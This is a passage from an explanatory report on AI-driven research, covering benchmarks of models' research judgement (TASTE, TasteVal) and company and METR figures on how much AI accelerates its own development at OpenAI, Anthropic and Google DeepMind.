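Most of the AI ideas were also close to existing work. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods used the same basic approach, which built on a published one. Without the survey of earlier work, the AI researchers did noticeably worse, though this was tested in only one run. But the human ideas were no more original. An AI judge gave the winning AI methods novelty scores of 39 and 42 on two of the problems, and gave the human ideas 36 and 41. When the AI researchers had to keep proposing methods until the judge found one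 new enough, the scores rose to 64 and 66. The more novel methods did as well or better on the main tests, but in a broader check of the models' behaviour, one did much better and the other did worse. AI can evidently produce unusual ideas on request, but all of these were ways to improve a known kind of training, and none was a breakthrough on the scale of the transformer.

The AI researchers could succeed by trying many methods because a score showed which ones worked. Without such a score, somebody has to judge which ideas deserve an experiment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models make this judgement, using pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had rated the proposals and discussed their disagreements, and the test used 92 pairs on which these researchers had clear opinions. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as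 the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for people.

With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so even the best model may have been little better than chance. In November, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it, according to Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). However, the test measures agreement with the researchers, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better.

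*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring results. It gave models eight AI research problems and up to 40 hours on one chip. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second AI wrote all the code. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt set the standard. The best experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same results (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

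This is direct evidence that AI can ease the shortage of computing power for experiments, since choosing experiments 2.3 times as well is like using a chip 2.3 times as fast. The models' efficiency has also doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months, and that pace hasn't picked up. The latest models have mostly become faster at reaching results that experts can also reach.

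The two tests cover different parts of research. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and gave the models a fixed goal, whereas Baig and colleagues asked which project was worth starting. The models do well when given such a goal but have so far shown little ability to choose projects. That is a problem if AGI needs a breakthrough, because researchers looking for one have to decide what to work on long before they have a score to check their choice against.

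### How much AI speeds up its own development

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does. In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

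*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a more precise figure for Anthropic, taken from the company's own *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Measurements* proposes three measures that AI companies could publish regularly, including the share of research and development that AI does. The measured share depends on how a company divides research into pieces and what it counts as leading one. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor such figures.

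An earlier Anthropic essay, *When AI builds itself*, gives a much higher figure, with Claude writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's software as of May 2026. The two figures don't conflict, since an AI can write most of the code for a project that a person has chosen and directs. Anthropic also says in the essay that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people.

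Neither figure shows how much faster the research goes. METR tried to measure this using the company's internal data, the scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Globaia, an outside summary of the results, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. Since the whole speed-up is one doubling, AI's share is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts because of this figure.

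Most of the gain came from AI helping human researchers. AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

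Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. One model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and investment in the organisation. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

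The situation may have changed in the weeks between the two statements, during which the company released several models. The October report is better evidence for the period it covers, because it rests on measurements, while the head of a company has reasons to describe its progress favourably. Both statements could also be true. Google DeepMind might need more and more help from AI to keep improving its models at a steady rate, just as the chip industry needed more and more researchers to sustain Moore's law.
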